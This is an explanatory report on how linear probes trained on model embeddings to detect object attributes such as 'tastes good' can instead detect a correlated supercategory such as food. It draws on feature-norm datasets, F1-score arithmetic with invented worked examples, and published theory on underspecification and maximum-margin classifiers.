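# When attribute probes detect a category instead of the attribute

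## Attributes, categories and linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal vectors of a machine-learning model to find out what information those vectors carry. Training changes only the probe, not the model. Researchers often probe for attributes of everyday objects, such as whether a thing has wheels, is dangerous or tastes good. If a probe predicts "tastes good" accurately for objects absent from its training data, researchers take this as evidence that the model's vectors contain information about taste. The evidence is weaker if nearly everything that tastes good is a food, because a probe that only detects food would score almost as well.

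A *concept* is a kind of object that a dataset labels and represents as one item, such as plum, cake, dog or chair. An *attribute* is a property that a concept has or lacks, which psychologists also call a feature or a norm. The *extension* of an attribute is the set of concepts in a dataset that have it, so the extension of "tastes good" includes plum and cake but not chair. A *supercategory* is a broad taxonomic class that contains many concepts, such as food, animal or vehicle. The attribute "tastes good" and the supercategory food overlap heavily but differ in meaning, since many foods, such as raw flour, do not taste good. An *embedding* is the vector, often several hundred numbers long, that a model uses to represent a word, an image or a concept.

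### Feature norms

The attribute labels come from *feature norms*, which psychologists have collected since the 1970s by asking people to write down the properties of a named concept. The most widely used set, the McRae norms of 2005, covers 541 concrete objects. It keeps a feature for a concept only if at least 5 of 30 participants named it, according to *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013). That paper presents the CSLB norms, which cover 638 concepts and use much the same method. Each participant saw a word such as "zebra", picked a relation from a menu ("is", "has", "does", "made of", or a blank for anything else) and typed the rest, giving at least five features per concept. Thirty people saw each concept, and the published norms keep every feature that at least two of them gave.

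Raw answers need a lot of editing before they can serve as labels. The team at the Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) split compound answers, so that "has a long neck" also counted as "has a neck", and merged answers that differed only in wording. For apple, according to the CSLB's *Property Norms* page, they merged "tastes good", "is tasty", "is delicious" and "is yummy" into "is tasty".

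The finished norms record what people thought to mention, which is much less than what they know. People tend to list what sets a concept apart and skip what is obvious. *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5* (2023) points out that participants rarely list that tigers have DNA, breathe or are alive. In the McRae norms, tiger has the feature "has teeth" but cat does not, as Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) note in *Seeing What Tastes Good*. Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, found that the CSLB norms list falcon as a bird but not as an animal.

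*AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of how large the gaps in people's feature lists are. Most people list "has a long neck" for giraffes and swans and for little else, but when asked directly, they agree that ducks, beer bottles and cellos have long necks too. Suresh and colleagues had one language model judge every concept-feature pair that nobody had listed, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o recheck the pairs that the first model accepted. This raised the average number of features per concept from about 20 to about 700. They acknowledge that some of the additions may be false positives.

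These gaps are a problem for probes because a classifier needs negative examples as well as positive ones. A researcher who treats every unlisted pair as a negative will train the probe to predict that cats have no teeth, and will count a correct prediction about cats as an error.

Ratings avoid the problem, since every concept receives a value on every attribute. Jeffrey Binder and colleagues proposed them for a different reason in *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation* (2016). They argued that yes-or-no features are themselves complex concepts, which leaves open what the basic components of meaning are. Their database, the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Brain-Based Semantic Representations*, holds mean ratings of 535 English words on 65 attributes tied to experience, such as brightness, pain and movement of the upper body. Participants rated on a seven-point scale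 how strongly they associated a word with an attribute. Ratings don't determine which concepts have an attribute until somebody picks a cut-off, so work on categories relies mostly on yes-or-no labels.

### McRae×THINGS

Oneata and colleagues used GPT-4o to fill the gaps in the McRae norms. Their dataset, McRae×THINGS, combines attributes from the norms with concepts from THINGS, a database of object images. They began with 2,524 attributes, dropped those that applied to fewer than five concepts and merged near-duplicates such as "used by soldiers" and "used by the army", which left 278. (Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Splits Are Equal*, reuse the dataset and count 277.) For each of the 1,854 THINGS concepts, they then asked GPT-4o whether each attribute was a common trait of the concept, and included a short definition to clarify ambiguous words. This took over 515,000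 queries and cost $127.64.

The number of concepts with the attribute "tastes good" grew from 28 to 335, with "lays eggs" from 39 to 83, and with "is dangerous" from 121 to 299. Part of this growth comes from the longer list of concepts. As a share of all concepts, "tastes good" rose from about 5% to 18%, while "is dangerous" fell from about 22% to 16%. GPT-4o's judgement therefore accounts for far more of the concepts now listed under the taste attribute than under the danger attribute.

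To check the labels, Oneata and colleagues took ten attributes, one of each type in the McRae norms, and found that GPT-4o had accepted 94–100% of the pairs listed by people. This check can reveal positives that GPT-4o missed but not those it wrongly added, and for "tastes good" GPT-4o added more than nine-tenths of the positives. Some pairs also have no clear answer. Oneata and colleagues give the examples of whether a corkscrew is dangerous and whether tomato sauce is sweet. When Suresh and colleagues collected at least five human judgements on each of about 10,500 pairs, the judges disagreed on about 40% of them.

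### Supercategory labels

*THINGS* also supplies the category labels. Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) built it by filtering a list of concrete English nouns down to 1,854 concepts that people could name from a photograph, and gathering 26,107 images of them, at least 12 per concept. To find the broad categories, they asked 20 online workers per concept to propose a category and another 20 to choose the most fitting one. They kept the 27 categories with at least 15 members, which together covered 926 concepts, about half the database. The largest were food (137 concepts) and animal (95).

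In *THINGSplus*, Stoinski, Perkuhn and Hebart (2023) extended the list to 53 categories. They accepted candidate categories that fewer workers had named, and decided the membership of every category by hand instead of relying on the workers' agreement. Under these labels, 1,448 concepts belong to at least one supercategory, and 664 of those belong to two or more (chainsaw belongs to six). The other 406 concepts, including altar and fire, belong to none.

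The choice between the two label sets affects the running example. In the 2019 labels, 12.73% of the concepts, or about 236, fall under food, vegetable, fruit, dessert or drink. GPT-4o marked 335 concepts as tasting good, so at least 99 of these lie outside the workers' edible categories. Many are probably foods on which the workers failed to agree, and assigning categories by hand should reduce their number. The share of an attribute's extension that lies within one supercategory therefore depends on which labels are used.

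### The probing procedure

The standard procedure starts by giving each concept a single embedding. For an image model, Oneata and colleagues ran all of a concept's THINGS images through the model and averaged the last layer's output over the positions within each image, then over the images. The embedding therefore reflects whatever the photographs contain. Probes on two of the image models labelled tablecloth as having four legs, probably because tablecloths appear in photographs on tables.

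Among text models, older word embeddings such as GloVe assign each word one fixed vector, which a researcher can use directly. Newer language models, such as Google's Gemma, produce a different vector for a word in each sentence, so Oneata and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten short sentences about each concept and averaged the vectors for the concept's name across them.

The next step is to fit one logistic regression per attribute. For a concept with embedding $x$, the probe computes the probability that the concept has the attribute as

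$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w \cdot x + b))}$$

Here $w$ is a vector with one weight for each dimension of the embedding, $w \cdot x$ is the sum of the embedding's numbers, each multiplied by its weight, and $b$ is a constant. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ so that $p(x)$ is as close as possible to 1 for the concepts in the extension and to 0 for the rest. The probe outputs "yes" when $p(x)$ exceeds one half, or equivalently when $w \cdot x + b$ is positive. The probe therefore places a flat boundary through the space of embeddings, with the predicted positives on one side. A small neural network could fit a curved boundary, but Oneata and colleagues judged that their attributes have too few positive examples to train one without severe overfitting.

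Probes are tested on concepts they were not trained on. Oneata and colleagues randomly divided the concepts into five parts, each with about the same share of positives. They trained on four parts and tested on the fifth, rotating until every part had served as the test set. They did this twice with different divisions and averaged the ten scores. For "tastes good", each round trains on about 1,483 concepts, 268 of them positive, and tests on about 371, 67 of them positive. Fircă and colleagues describe random division as the common approach in this field. It guarantees that if plum is in the test set, the probe was not trained on it, although many other foods will be in the training set.

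### Scoring a probe

Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because most concepts lack any given attribute. A classifier that answered "no" every time would be right about 304 of the 371 test concepts, or 82%, without finding a single thing that tastes good. Researchers therefore use precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the true positives that the probe finds. The *F1 score* is their harmonic mean:

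$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the probe labels 60 of the 371 test concepts as tasting good, and 48 of those labels are correct. Its precision is 48/60, or 0.80. Since 67 test concepts taste good, its recall is 48/67, or about 0.72. Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is about 0.76. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a probe cannot get a high F1 by labeling every concept as tasting good or by labeling only the safest cases that way.

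F1 scores are hard to compare across attributes because random guessing scores higher when an attribute is common. *F1 selectivity* corrects only for this difference, by subtracting the F1 score expected from guessing at the attribute's base rate. About 18% of the concepts taste good, so answering "yes" for a random 18% of them would give a precision, recall and F1 of about 0.18. The example probe's F1 selectivity is therefore 0.76 − 0.18 = 0.58.

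Published scores are usually these values multiplied by 100. The best model that Oneata and colleagues tested was SigLIP, an image encoder that Google trained on pictures paired with text. Averaged over all attributes, its probes had a precision of 67.5, a recall of 58.4, an F1 of 61.5 and a selectivity of 50.1. At that recall, the probes missed about two in five of the concepts that had the attribute.

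### How researchers read the scores

Researchers usually take a high score to mean that the embedding encodes the attribute in a form that a linear classifier can detect. They reason that a weighted sum can compute little by itself, and that memorising the training concepts would not help the probe when it is tested on unseen ones, so the information must already be in the embedding.

Oneata and colleagues compared what different kinds of models represent. Gemma, which learned from text alone, reached an average selectivity of 49.8, almost level with SigLIP. Swin-V2, an image encoder trained without captions, reached 47.0, while an untrained SigLIP with random weights scored 15.4. Oneata and colleagues were surprised that image-only encoders did about as well as the language models even on attributes that concern an object's function or general knowledge about it. Sweetness is not visible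 in a photograph, yet Swin-V2 scored 72.9 on "tastes sweet" and Gemma scored 71.8.

A low score is hard to interpret because it may reflect how a researcher extracted the embedding. Gemma's average selectivity was 18.8 when Oneata and colleagues used the bare word and the model's input layer. With the same labels and type of probe, it rose to 49.8 when they put the word into sentences, took the vector of its last fragment and averaged over the upper half of the layers.

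A high score shows that an embedding encodes an attribute only if nothing else in the embedding picks out the same concepts. In 2018, Sommerauer and Fokkens questioned whether this condition holds, using beaks as an example. Most animals with a beak are birds, and birds have similar embeddings, so a classifier for "has a beak" may succeed because of that similarity, even if the embeddings don't represent beaks. Oneata and colleagues give the same caution about their own results for taste.

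## How a category can stand in for an attribute

A probe learns an attribute from labels alone. To train a probe for "tastes good", a researcher labels the embedding of plum "yes" and the embedding of chair "no", but never defines tasting good. Any rule that gives the right answers for the labelled concepts fits the data equally well, whether or not it concerns taste.

The philosopher W. V. Quine described the underlying problem in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). The terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" differ in meaning but may apply to exactly the same animals. A teacher who explained "has a heart" only by sorting animals into two groups could not rule out that the pupil had learned "has a kidney". A researcher who trains a probe on "tastes good" has similar difficulty ruling out that the probe has learned "is a food".

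Testing the probe on unseen concepts does not solve this problem. When researchers divide the concepts at random, the test set has about the same mix of tasty foods, bad-tasting foods and non-foods as the training set. A probe that detects food will therefore make about as few errors on the test set as it did in training. The test can distinguish a probe that detects taste from one that detects food only through the few concepts, such as raw flour, for which the two would give different answers.

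### Underspecification

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) discusses the general form of this problem, which machine-learning researchers call *underspecification*. A task is underspecified if several models are equally accurate on data like the training data but behave differently on other data. In photographs, for example, birds mostly appear in nature and cars in cities, so a classifier can often label an image correctly from either the object or the background. Only unusual images, such as a bird in a street scene, show which one it uses.

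Teney and colleagues also define a degree of underspecification. They start from all the models a researcher could have obtained, which for a linear probe means every choice of $w$ and $b$. They look for the largest set of models that all have low error on the training and validation data but almost always make different predictions on data from some other distribution. The degree of underspecification is the size of this set as a share of all possible models. For a taste detector and a food detector, the other distribution would consist of foods that taste bad and non-foods that taste good.

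In one experiment, Teney and colleagues trained several models to answer questions about images and pushed each model to rely on different features. Three of the models gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data while using different parts of the images. The researchers conclude that accuracy on familiar data cannot show which model will do well on unfamiliar data without further assumptions.

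More labels can help if they cover the right cases. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) presents a method that learns several possible meanings of the training labels, then uses a few extra labels to choose among them. For the taste probe, a label for raw flour would be useful, but another hundred for cakes and chairs would not.

A recent experiment on image models shows that a probe's accuracy can reveal little about what it detects. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes on the image classifier ResNet50 to detect 148 kinds of object in photographs. For horses, they trained a probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then collected 50 horseless images that this probe had mistaken for images of horses, and used them as the positive examples for a new probe. Across all 148 kinds of object, the standard probes correctly classified an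 average of 81% of the test images. The new probes, whose training images never contained the object, correctly classified 74%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also compared the directions of the two probes' weight vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Probes for sinks and toilets, which appear in similar scenes, had a similarity of only 0.44. They infer that standard probes rely heavily on features that merely accompany the object. This inference is weaker than the result about accuracy because they chose the new probe's positive examples from images that the standard probe had already accepted, which makes some similarity inevitable.

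### The category rule

For attributes, a simple calculation shows how well a probe could score by detecting a category. Let $A$ be the extension of an attribute and $S$ a supercategory. The *category rule* predicts the attribute for every member of $S$ and for nothing else. It answers "yes" for $|S|$ concepts, where the bars stand for the number of members in a set, and it is right about the $|A \cap S|$ concepts that belong to both sets. Therefore

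$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap S|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap S|}{|A|}$$

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so its reciprocal is the average of their reciprocals:

$$\frac{1}{F_1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|S|}{|A \cap S|} + \frac{|A|}{|A \cap S|}\right), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2|A \cap S|}{|A| + |S|}$$

*Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (2023) notes that the F1 score is also known as the Sørensen-Dice coefficient, which measures how much two sets overlap. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no members. Items outside both sets don't affect it. Adding a thousand pieces of furniture to the dataset would raise the accuracy of the food rule for "tastes good", because the rule correctly excludes furniture, but would leave its F1 unchanged.

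The rule's recall is the share of the extension that lies in $S$. For the best-matching supercategory, this share is the attribute's *supercategory purity*, which Fircă and colleagues call supercategory dominance. An attribute can have high purity even if the category rule predicts it badly, because purity doesn't depend on how many members of $S$ lack the attribute.

A researcher who applies the rule has to choose $S$, and the categories in THINGSplus overlap. Dogs, for instance, are both mammals and animals. For "has four legs", mammal should give higher precision than animal because it excludes birds, fish and insects. The fairest comparison for a probe is the category with the highest F1.

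### Attributes that nearly match a category

Suppose that a dataset contains 200 foods and that 190 concepts taste good, of which 180 are foods. These numbers are invented. The food rule has a precision of 180/200, or 0.90, and a recall of 180/190, or 0.95. Its F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 180}{190 + 200} \approx 0.92$$

An F1 of 0.90 on this attribute is equally consistent with a probe that detects taste with some errors and one that detects food almost perfectly. Food is also easy to detect. Oneata and colleagues found that probes for "is food" scored highly on every model they tested, and they point out that a model can learn to recognise food from its appearance alone.

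A high F1 selectivity also doesn't show that a probe detects the attribute rather than the category. If the invented dataset had 1,854 concepts, like THINGS, random guessing at the base rate would have an F1 of about 0.10, and the food rule's selectivity would still be 0.82.

The probe's individual answers are more informative than its score about whether it detects taste or food. The food rule misclassifies 20 foods that do not taste good and 10 non-foods that do. A probe that detects taste should get most of these 30 concepts right, while one that detects food should get most of them wrong. A random five-way split puts only about six of them in each test set, too few to affect the score much.

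For some real attributes, even fewer concepts separate the attribute from the category. Nearly every bird has a beak, and few other animals do, though octopuses and turtles are among them. If the concepts with the attribute were exactly those in the category, as may be true of animals with hearts and animals with kidneys, no label in the dataset could separate the two.

The choice of category labels affects this comparison too. In the original THINGS labels, 137 concepts are listed as food, whereas GPT-4o marked 335 as tasting good. Even if all 137 foods were among the 335, the food rule's F1 would be only $2 \times 137 / (335 + 137)$, or 0.58. A probe that scored 0.80 would beat the rule easily, but it might still be detecting food, because many foods lack the food label.

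### Attributes within a larger category

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 concepts eat grass and that all of them are among the dataset's 150 animals. The animal rule finds every grass-eater, so its recall is 1, but only 30 of its 150 "yes" answers are correct, a precision of 0.20. Its F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 30}{30 + 150} \approx 0.33$$

To reach an F1 of 0.90 here, a probe must separate cows and sheep from most of the 120 animals that do not eat grass, so the embedding must contain something more specific than whether a thing is an animal. An F1 of 0.30 would be as ambiguous as 0.90 was for taste, because a probe that only detects animals could achieve it.

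The same score should be read differently for "eats grass" and "tastes good" because the two attributes differ in how many members of the category lack them. For each attribute, almost all the items that have it belong to one category. Purity is 1.0 for "eats grass" and 0.95 for "tastes good", so purity alone would suggest that "eats grass" is the more doubtful of the two.

Oneata and colleagues mention both kinds of attribute when discussing possible confounds in their results. They describe things that taste good or sweet as subsets of food, and note that many motion attributes, which for them include "eats grass", apply only to some animals. In both cases they warn that a probe may have learned a closely correlated attribute that is more visible in the images or text.

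### Attributes that span several categories

An attribute such as "is dangerous" applies to weapons, animals, drugs and diseases, so no single category matches it well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 concepts are dangerous, including 40 of the dataset's 50 weapons and 20 of its 25 predators. A rule that labels all weapons, and nothing else, as dangerous has an F1 of $2 \times 40 / (100 + 50)$, or 0.53.

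A probe can also combine categories. If one direction in the embeddings distinguishes weapons and another distinguishes predators, a linear probe can give weight to both and output "yes" for either. In the example, 60 of this combined rule's 75 "yes" outputs would be correct, for an F1 of $2 \times 60 / (100 + 75)$, or 0.69. Attributes that span categories are still better evidence than attributes confined to one, but researchers have to consider combinations. Dangerous concepts from neither group, such as diseases, are a useful check because a detector of weapons and predators would miss them.

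"Has four legs" may be a real example. Fircă and colleagues note that dogs and chairs share this attribute, yet it is concentrated in mammals, a pattern they call *attribute-supercategory entanglement*. A probe could do well by detecting mammals and certain furniture. When Oneata and colleagues looked at a few predictions from four models, the probes on all four labelled kangaroo as four-legged, contrary to GPT-4o's label. A mammal detector would make this error, but so might a probe that counted the kangaroo's forelimbs as legs.

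The scores in the same comparison are consistent with the suspicion that categories help probes. On Swin-V2's embeddings, the probe for four legs had a selectivity of 78.5 and the probe for danger only 38.7. But danger may also be harder to recognise in a photograph, and people disagree more about which things are dangerous.

### Negative examples from other categories

Even when the positive examples are varied, a category can stand in for the attribute if all the negative examples come from outside that category. Sommerauer and Fokkens ran into this problem while building a dataset with reliable negatives. People leave so many true features unlisted that the two researchers looked instead for features that rule out the target attribute. Being a food almost certainly rules out having wheels, for example, so every food could serve as a negative for "has wheels".

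This method produced correct labels but made the task easy. The negative examples for "has wheels" were largely foods, animals and plants. As Sommerauer and Fokkens point out, a classifier could succeed by distinguishing vehicles from these groups, without any information about wheels.

Adding other kinds of wheeled object to the positives would not stop a category from standing in for the attribute. If the positives are 60 wheeled objects, including cars, suitcases, office chairs and wheelbarrows, and the 200 negatives are all foods, animals or plants, then the rule "is not a food, animal or plant" is right every time and has an F1 of 1. A linear probe can represent this rule as easily as its opposite, because reversing the sign of $w$ and $b$ turns a detector of foods, animals and plants into a detector of everything else.

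If the researcher then adds 140 manufactured objects without wheels, such as boats, sledges and tables, the rule labels 200 objects as having wheels when only 60 do. Its F1 drops to $2 \times 60 / (60 + 200)$, or 0.46, even though the positive examples are the same. The F1 of a probe that detects wheels would drop little or not at all. Boats and sledges are *matched negatives* for cars, meaning concepts that lack the attribute but share a category with concepts that have it.

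Sommerauer and Fokkens expected classifiers to fail on "made of wood" and "is black", since text seldom mentions either attribute, but the classifiers did fairly well on both. They suspected a similar bias behind both results. Many of the negative examples for "made of wood" were animals and foods, and many of the positive examples for "is black" were animals.

McRae×THINGS largely avoids the problem because GPT-4o judged every attribute for all 1,854 concepts. The negatives for "has wheels" therefore include the vehicles without wheels.

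### Stand-ins other than supercategories

A probe can beat every supercategory rule and still not detect the attribute, because it may be detecting a narrower category. Sommerauer and Fokkens expected word embeddings to contain little information about colour, but suggested that a classifier might succeed on part of "is red" by recognising red fruits. A rule that labels every fruit as red would score badly, since it would include bananas and limes. A probe that recognised only a cluster of similar fruits, such as strawberries, raspberries and cherries, would do better without representing redness.

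For the same reason, a high score on "eats grass" is limited evidence that a probe detects the attribute. Suppose 35 of the invented dataset's 150 animals are hoofed mammals and 27 of these eat grass. A probe that detected hoofed mammals would have an F1 of $2 \times 27 / (30 + 35)$, or 0.83. An F1 of 0.90 would be higher than that too, but a researcher can always look for a narrower group that fits better.

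The stand-in can be something that often appears with an object, rather than a group of similar things that the object belongs to. The probes that labelled tablecloths as four-legged were probably responding to the tables in the photographs. Grass in the background could likewise help a probe pick out grazing animals.

Text embeddings can carry similar clues from the sentences around a word. Oneata and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o for new sentences that avoided mentioning each concept's attributes. With 50 sentences per concept, Gemma's average selectivity fell only from 44.4 to 43.8, so explicit mentions of attributes seem to have contributed little. However, a sentence about baking a cake can still indicate that cake is a food without describing its taste.

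## Why a probe tends to use the category signal

When a category and an attribute both fit the training labels, many boundaries can separate the examples, and which of the two a probe detects depends on how the embeddings are arranged and which boundary the classifier picks. Embeddings usually place different categories far apart, and standard classifiers give the most weight to the directions in which positive and negative examples differ most, so a probe tends to detect the category. Probes are also trained on few concepts relative to the number of embedding dimensions, so they can fit an exception such as raw flour without detecting taste.

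### Categories and attributes in word vectors

Researchers found about a decade ago that linear classifiers recover categories from word embeddings much more easily than most attributes. Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues (2015), in *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?*, tested four sets of word vectors on the McRae norms. They used properties with at least 25 positive examples: seven category labels, such as "a bird" and "a weapon", and 13 attributes, such as "is white", "is loud" and "is dangerous". The average F1 scores were:

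| Word vectors | Category labels | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| GloVe | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Distributional Memory | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Dependency-based word2vec | 0.73 | 0.37 |

Every category label scored higher than every attribute on all four models, with a lowest category score of 0.60 and a highest attribute score of 0.50. The attributes had more positive examples on average (61, compared with 42 for the category labels), so a shortage of positives does not explain their lower scores. Gaps in the norms may explain part of the difference, because a white object counted as a negative if few participants described it as white.

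Rubinstein and colleagues also discarded attributes that clearly matched a category, such as "has feathers", which they considered no different from "is a bird". Their low average therefore describes attributes for which detecting a single category would not help much. If they had kept "has feathers", it would presumably have scored about as well as "is a bird".

Rubinstein and colleagues attribute the result to how much the members of a category have in common. Animals usually have legs and mouths, make sounds and can die, and even if text gives only weak evidence of each fact, the evidence adds up. White things share little apart from being white. To check this explanation, the researchers compared each property with the five others that correlated with it most closely across the McRae concepts. The average correlation was 0.62 for category labels and 0.32 for attributes.

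Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, found a similar but less consistent pattern in the CSLB norms. They trained a probe for each of 775 features and compared the median F1 score of taxonomic and functional features with that of perceptual features, such as "is chewy" and "is triangular". Taxonomic and functional features scored higher on two of three sets of word vectors, with 95% confidence intervals for the difference of 7.7 to 24.0 points and 7.1 to 20.6 points. On the third set, the interval was −1.3 to 15.7 points, which includes zero. This comparison is weaker evidence about categories than the 2015 comparison because it groups functional features with taxonomic ones.

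Individual scores in the same experiment suggest that a category label is easy to detect only if its members resemble each other. All four of these features are taxonomic, but "is a boat" and "is seafood" scored above 50%, while "is a vessel" and "is an ingredient" scored below 50%.

Both experiments used word vectors from 2014 or earlier. A linear probe can detect many more attributes in newer models, but Oneata and colleagues replicated the advantage for taxonomic properties in 2025.

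### Why embeddings emphasise broad categories

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) offer an explanation for this arrangement in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They analysed a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict its properties. The network has two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, so its prediction is $\hat{y} = W^2 W^1 x$, and it is simple enough to solve exactly.

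The solution relies on the *singular value decomposition* of the table of items and properties, which splits the table into separate dimensions. Each dimension links a contrast between items to the properties that go with it. The singular value, $s$, measures how strong each dimension is in the data.

Saxe and colleagues use canary, salmon, oak and rose as an example. In a slightly extended version, all four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The contrast between animals and plants has a singular value of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. The contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have a singular value of 1. The broad contrast is stronger because shared properties contribute to it.

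If the network starts with very small weights, the time it needs to learn a dimension is approximately

$$t = \frac{\tau}{s} \ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\tau$ depends on the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is the dimension's small starting strength. Apart from the logarithm, the time is inversely proportional to $s$, so the network takes about 1.7 times as long to distinguish canary from salmon as to distinguish animals from plants. With a single layer of weights, the time is $\tau \ln(s/\varepsilon)$, which is nearly the same for every dimension. The result therefore applies to the deep network that produces the embeddings and not to the linear probe, which has only one layer.

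Even after training, the network represents the contrasts it learned first more strongly than the others. In the solution of Saxe and colleagues, the variation of the items along each dimension of the middle layer ends up proportional to $s$, so the contrast between animals and plants accounts for 1.73 times as much variation as the contrast between canary and salmon.

The same theory also indicates why a scattered attribute is harder to learn than a category. Saxe and colleagues consider a group of $K_o$ objects that tend to share $K_f$ features, within a noisy dataset of $N_o$ objects and $N_f$ features. They define the group's *coherence* as

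$$\mathcal{C} = \text{SNR} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more common the shared features are inside the group than outside it. The network learns the group as a category only if its coherence exceeds 1. In a dataset of 1,000 objects and 1,600 features with an SNR of 1, a group of 40 objects that share 40 features has a coherence of 1.26. For 40 objects that share only one feature, such as being red, the coherence is 0.03.

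These results rely on the simplifying assumptions that the network is linear, its inputs are uncorrelated, and the data form either a strict hierarchy or separate groups. Saxe and colleagues also show that the strongest contrasts can be at an intermediate level, such as bird rather than animal, if the groups at that level are very different from each other. For an attribute like "has a beak", this would make the confounding category easier to detect.

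In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) find the same arrangement in real embeddings. They measured how closely words are related in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. Closely related words appear near each other in text more often. They prove that if co-occurrence depends only on the distance between words in WordNet and declines with it, the main directions of variation in word2vec embeddings separate broad branches of the hierarchy before narrow ones. For words about organisms, every word has almost the same value along the first direction, the second direction separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

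Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on thousands of small hierarchies of 15 words each. In both word2vec and Google's Gemma 2B, the main directions of the word vectors matched the predicted ones much better than with shuffled words. For Gemma, they used the vectors the model uses to score possible next words, whereas probing studies usually take vectors from earlier layers. Their proof also does not cover how a model like Gemma learns.

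Image embeddings are organized less purely by kind of object. In *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) grouped the embeddings of image models into clusters and looked for labels that predicted the clusters. Some clusters corresponded to kinds of object, while others reflected scenes, materials, textures or combinations. Laina et al. point out that a model may have a cluster for red apples without representing red separately.

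### How the classifier chooses a boundary

Many boundaries may separate the positive training examples from the negative ones. A *maximum-margin* classifier picks the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest examples on either side. Logistic regression without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) behaves similarly. If a boundary separates the examples perfectly, larger weights always improve the fit, so the weights grow without limit. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that under ordinary gradient descent the direction of the weights approaches the maximum-margin direction, although other training algorithms may arrive at a different one.

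A small example shows how this favours the category. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. The first encodes the category, with 3 for foods and −3 for everything else. The second encodes the attribute, with 1 for things that taste good and −1 for things that do not. The training data contain one positive example, plum at (3, 1), and one negative example, chair at (−3, −1).

The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the two points, perpendicular to the line joining them. The weight vector is therefore (3, 1), and the constant $b$ is 0. Plum scores $3 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 10$ and chair scores −10. The category contributes nine-tenths of each score.

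A mint toothpaste that tastes good but is not a food is at (−3, 1). Its score is $3 \times (-3) + 1 \times 1 = -8$, so the probe wrongly outputs "no". Raw flour, at (3, −1), scores 8, so the probe wrongly outputs "yes". The second coordinate alone would have classified all four concepts correctly.

The probe uses the category here because that widens the margin. Each training example lies at a distance of 1 from the boundary with weights of (0, 1), which use only the attribute, and at a distance of 3 with weights of (1, 0), which use only the category. Weights of (3, 1) give a distance of $10/\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16, so adding the attribute to the category widens the margin only slightly.

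More generally, if the coordinates are $\pm a$ for the category and $\pm b$ for the attribute, toothpaste scores $b^2 - a^2$. The coordinate with the larger difference determines the answer, and its influence grows with the square of the difference. Rescaling both coordinates to the same size would remove the category's advantage, but toothpaste would then score 0, leaving the probe no basis for an answer.

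The example is deliberately extreme because no training concept separates taste from food. If the training data included raw flour as a matched negative, the maximum-margin weights would be (0, 1), and the probe would classify toothpaste correctly.

### When the embedding encodes the attribute perfectly

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use the category even when the attribute's own coordinates are enough to classify every training concept. They use "concept" to mean the property that a probe should detect, which this report calls the attribute.

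Most of their assumptions make the probe's task easy:

- The embedding is fixed and divides neatly into coordinates that encode the attribute and coordinates that encode something else, such as the category.
- The attribute coordinates alone can separate the positive from the negative training examples with a linear boundary.
- The classifier maximises the margin, and the data are centred so that its boundary passes through the origin.

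A "clean" classifier uses only the attribute coordinates. The training examples closest to the best clean classifier's boundary are its *margin points*. Kumar and colleagues also assume that a linear boundary in the other coordinates can separate the margin points by label. Under these conditions, the classifier with the largest margin always gives some weight to the other coordinates.

The proof starts from the clean classifier and adds a small amount of weight on the other coordinates. In the example of plum and chair, the clean weights are (0, 1) and the margin is 1. Changing the weights to (0.1, 1) raises plum's score from 1 to 1.3 and the length of the weight vector from 1 to about 1.005, so the margin becomes about 1.29. In a larger dataset, the same change moves every margin point away from the boundary. Other examples may move closer, but they start farther from the boundary than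 the margin points, so a small enough change still increases the margin.

The correlation therefore needs to hold only among the margin points, which may be a small part of the training set. A probe for "tastes good" could give weight to the category even if the category predicted the label poorly for most concepts, as long as it separated the hardest ones. Kumar and colleagues also prove a converse: when a single coordinate encodes the attribute, the probe uses other coordinates only if these assumptions hold.

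The theorem shows that a perfectly encoded attribute does not guarantee a clean probe, but it does not establish how much weight the probe gives the other coordinates. The weight on the category could be tiny, or so large that the probe detects little else. The two-coordinate example suggests that the weight is large when the embedding separates categories widely.

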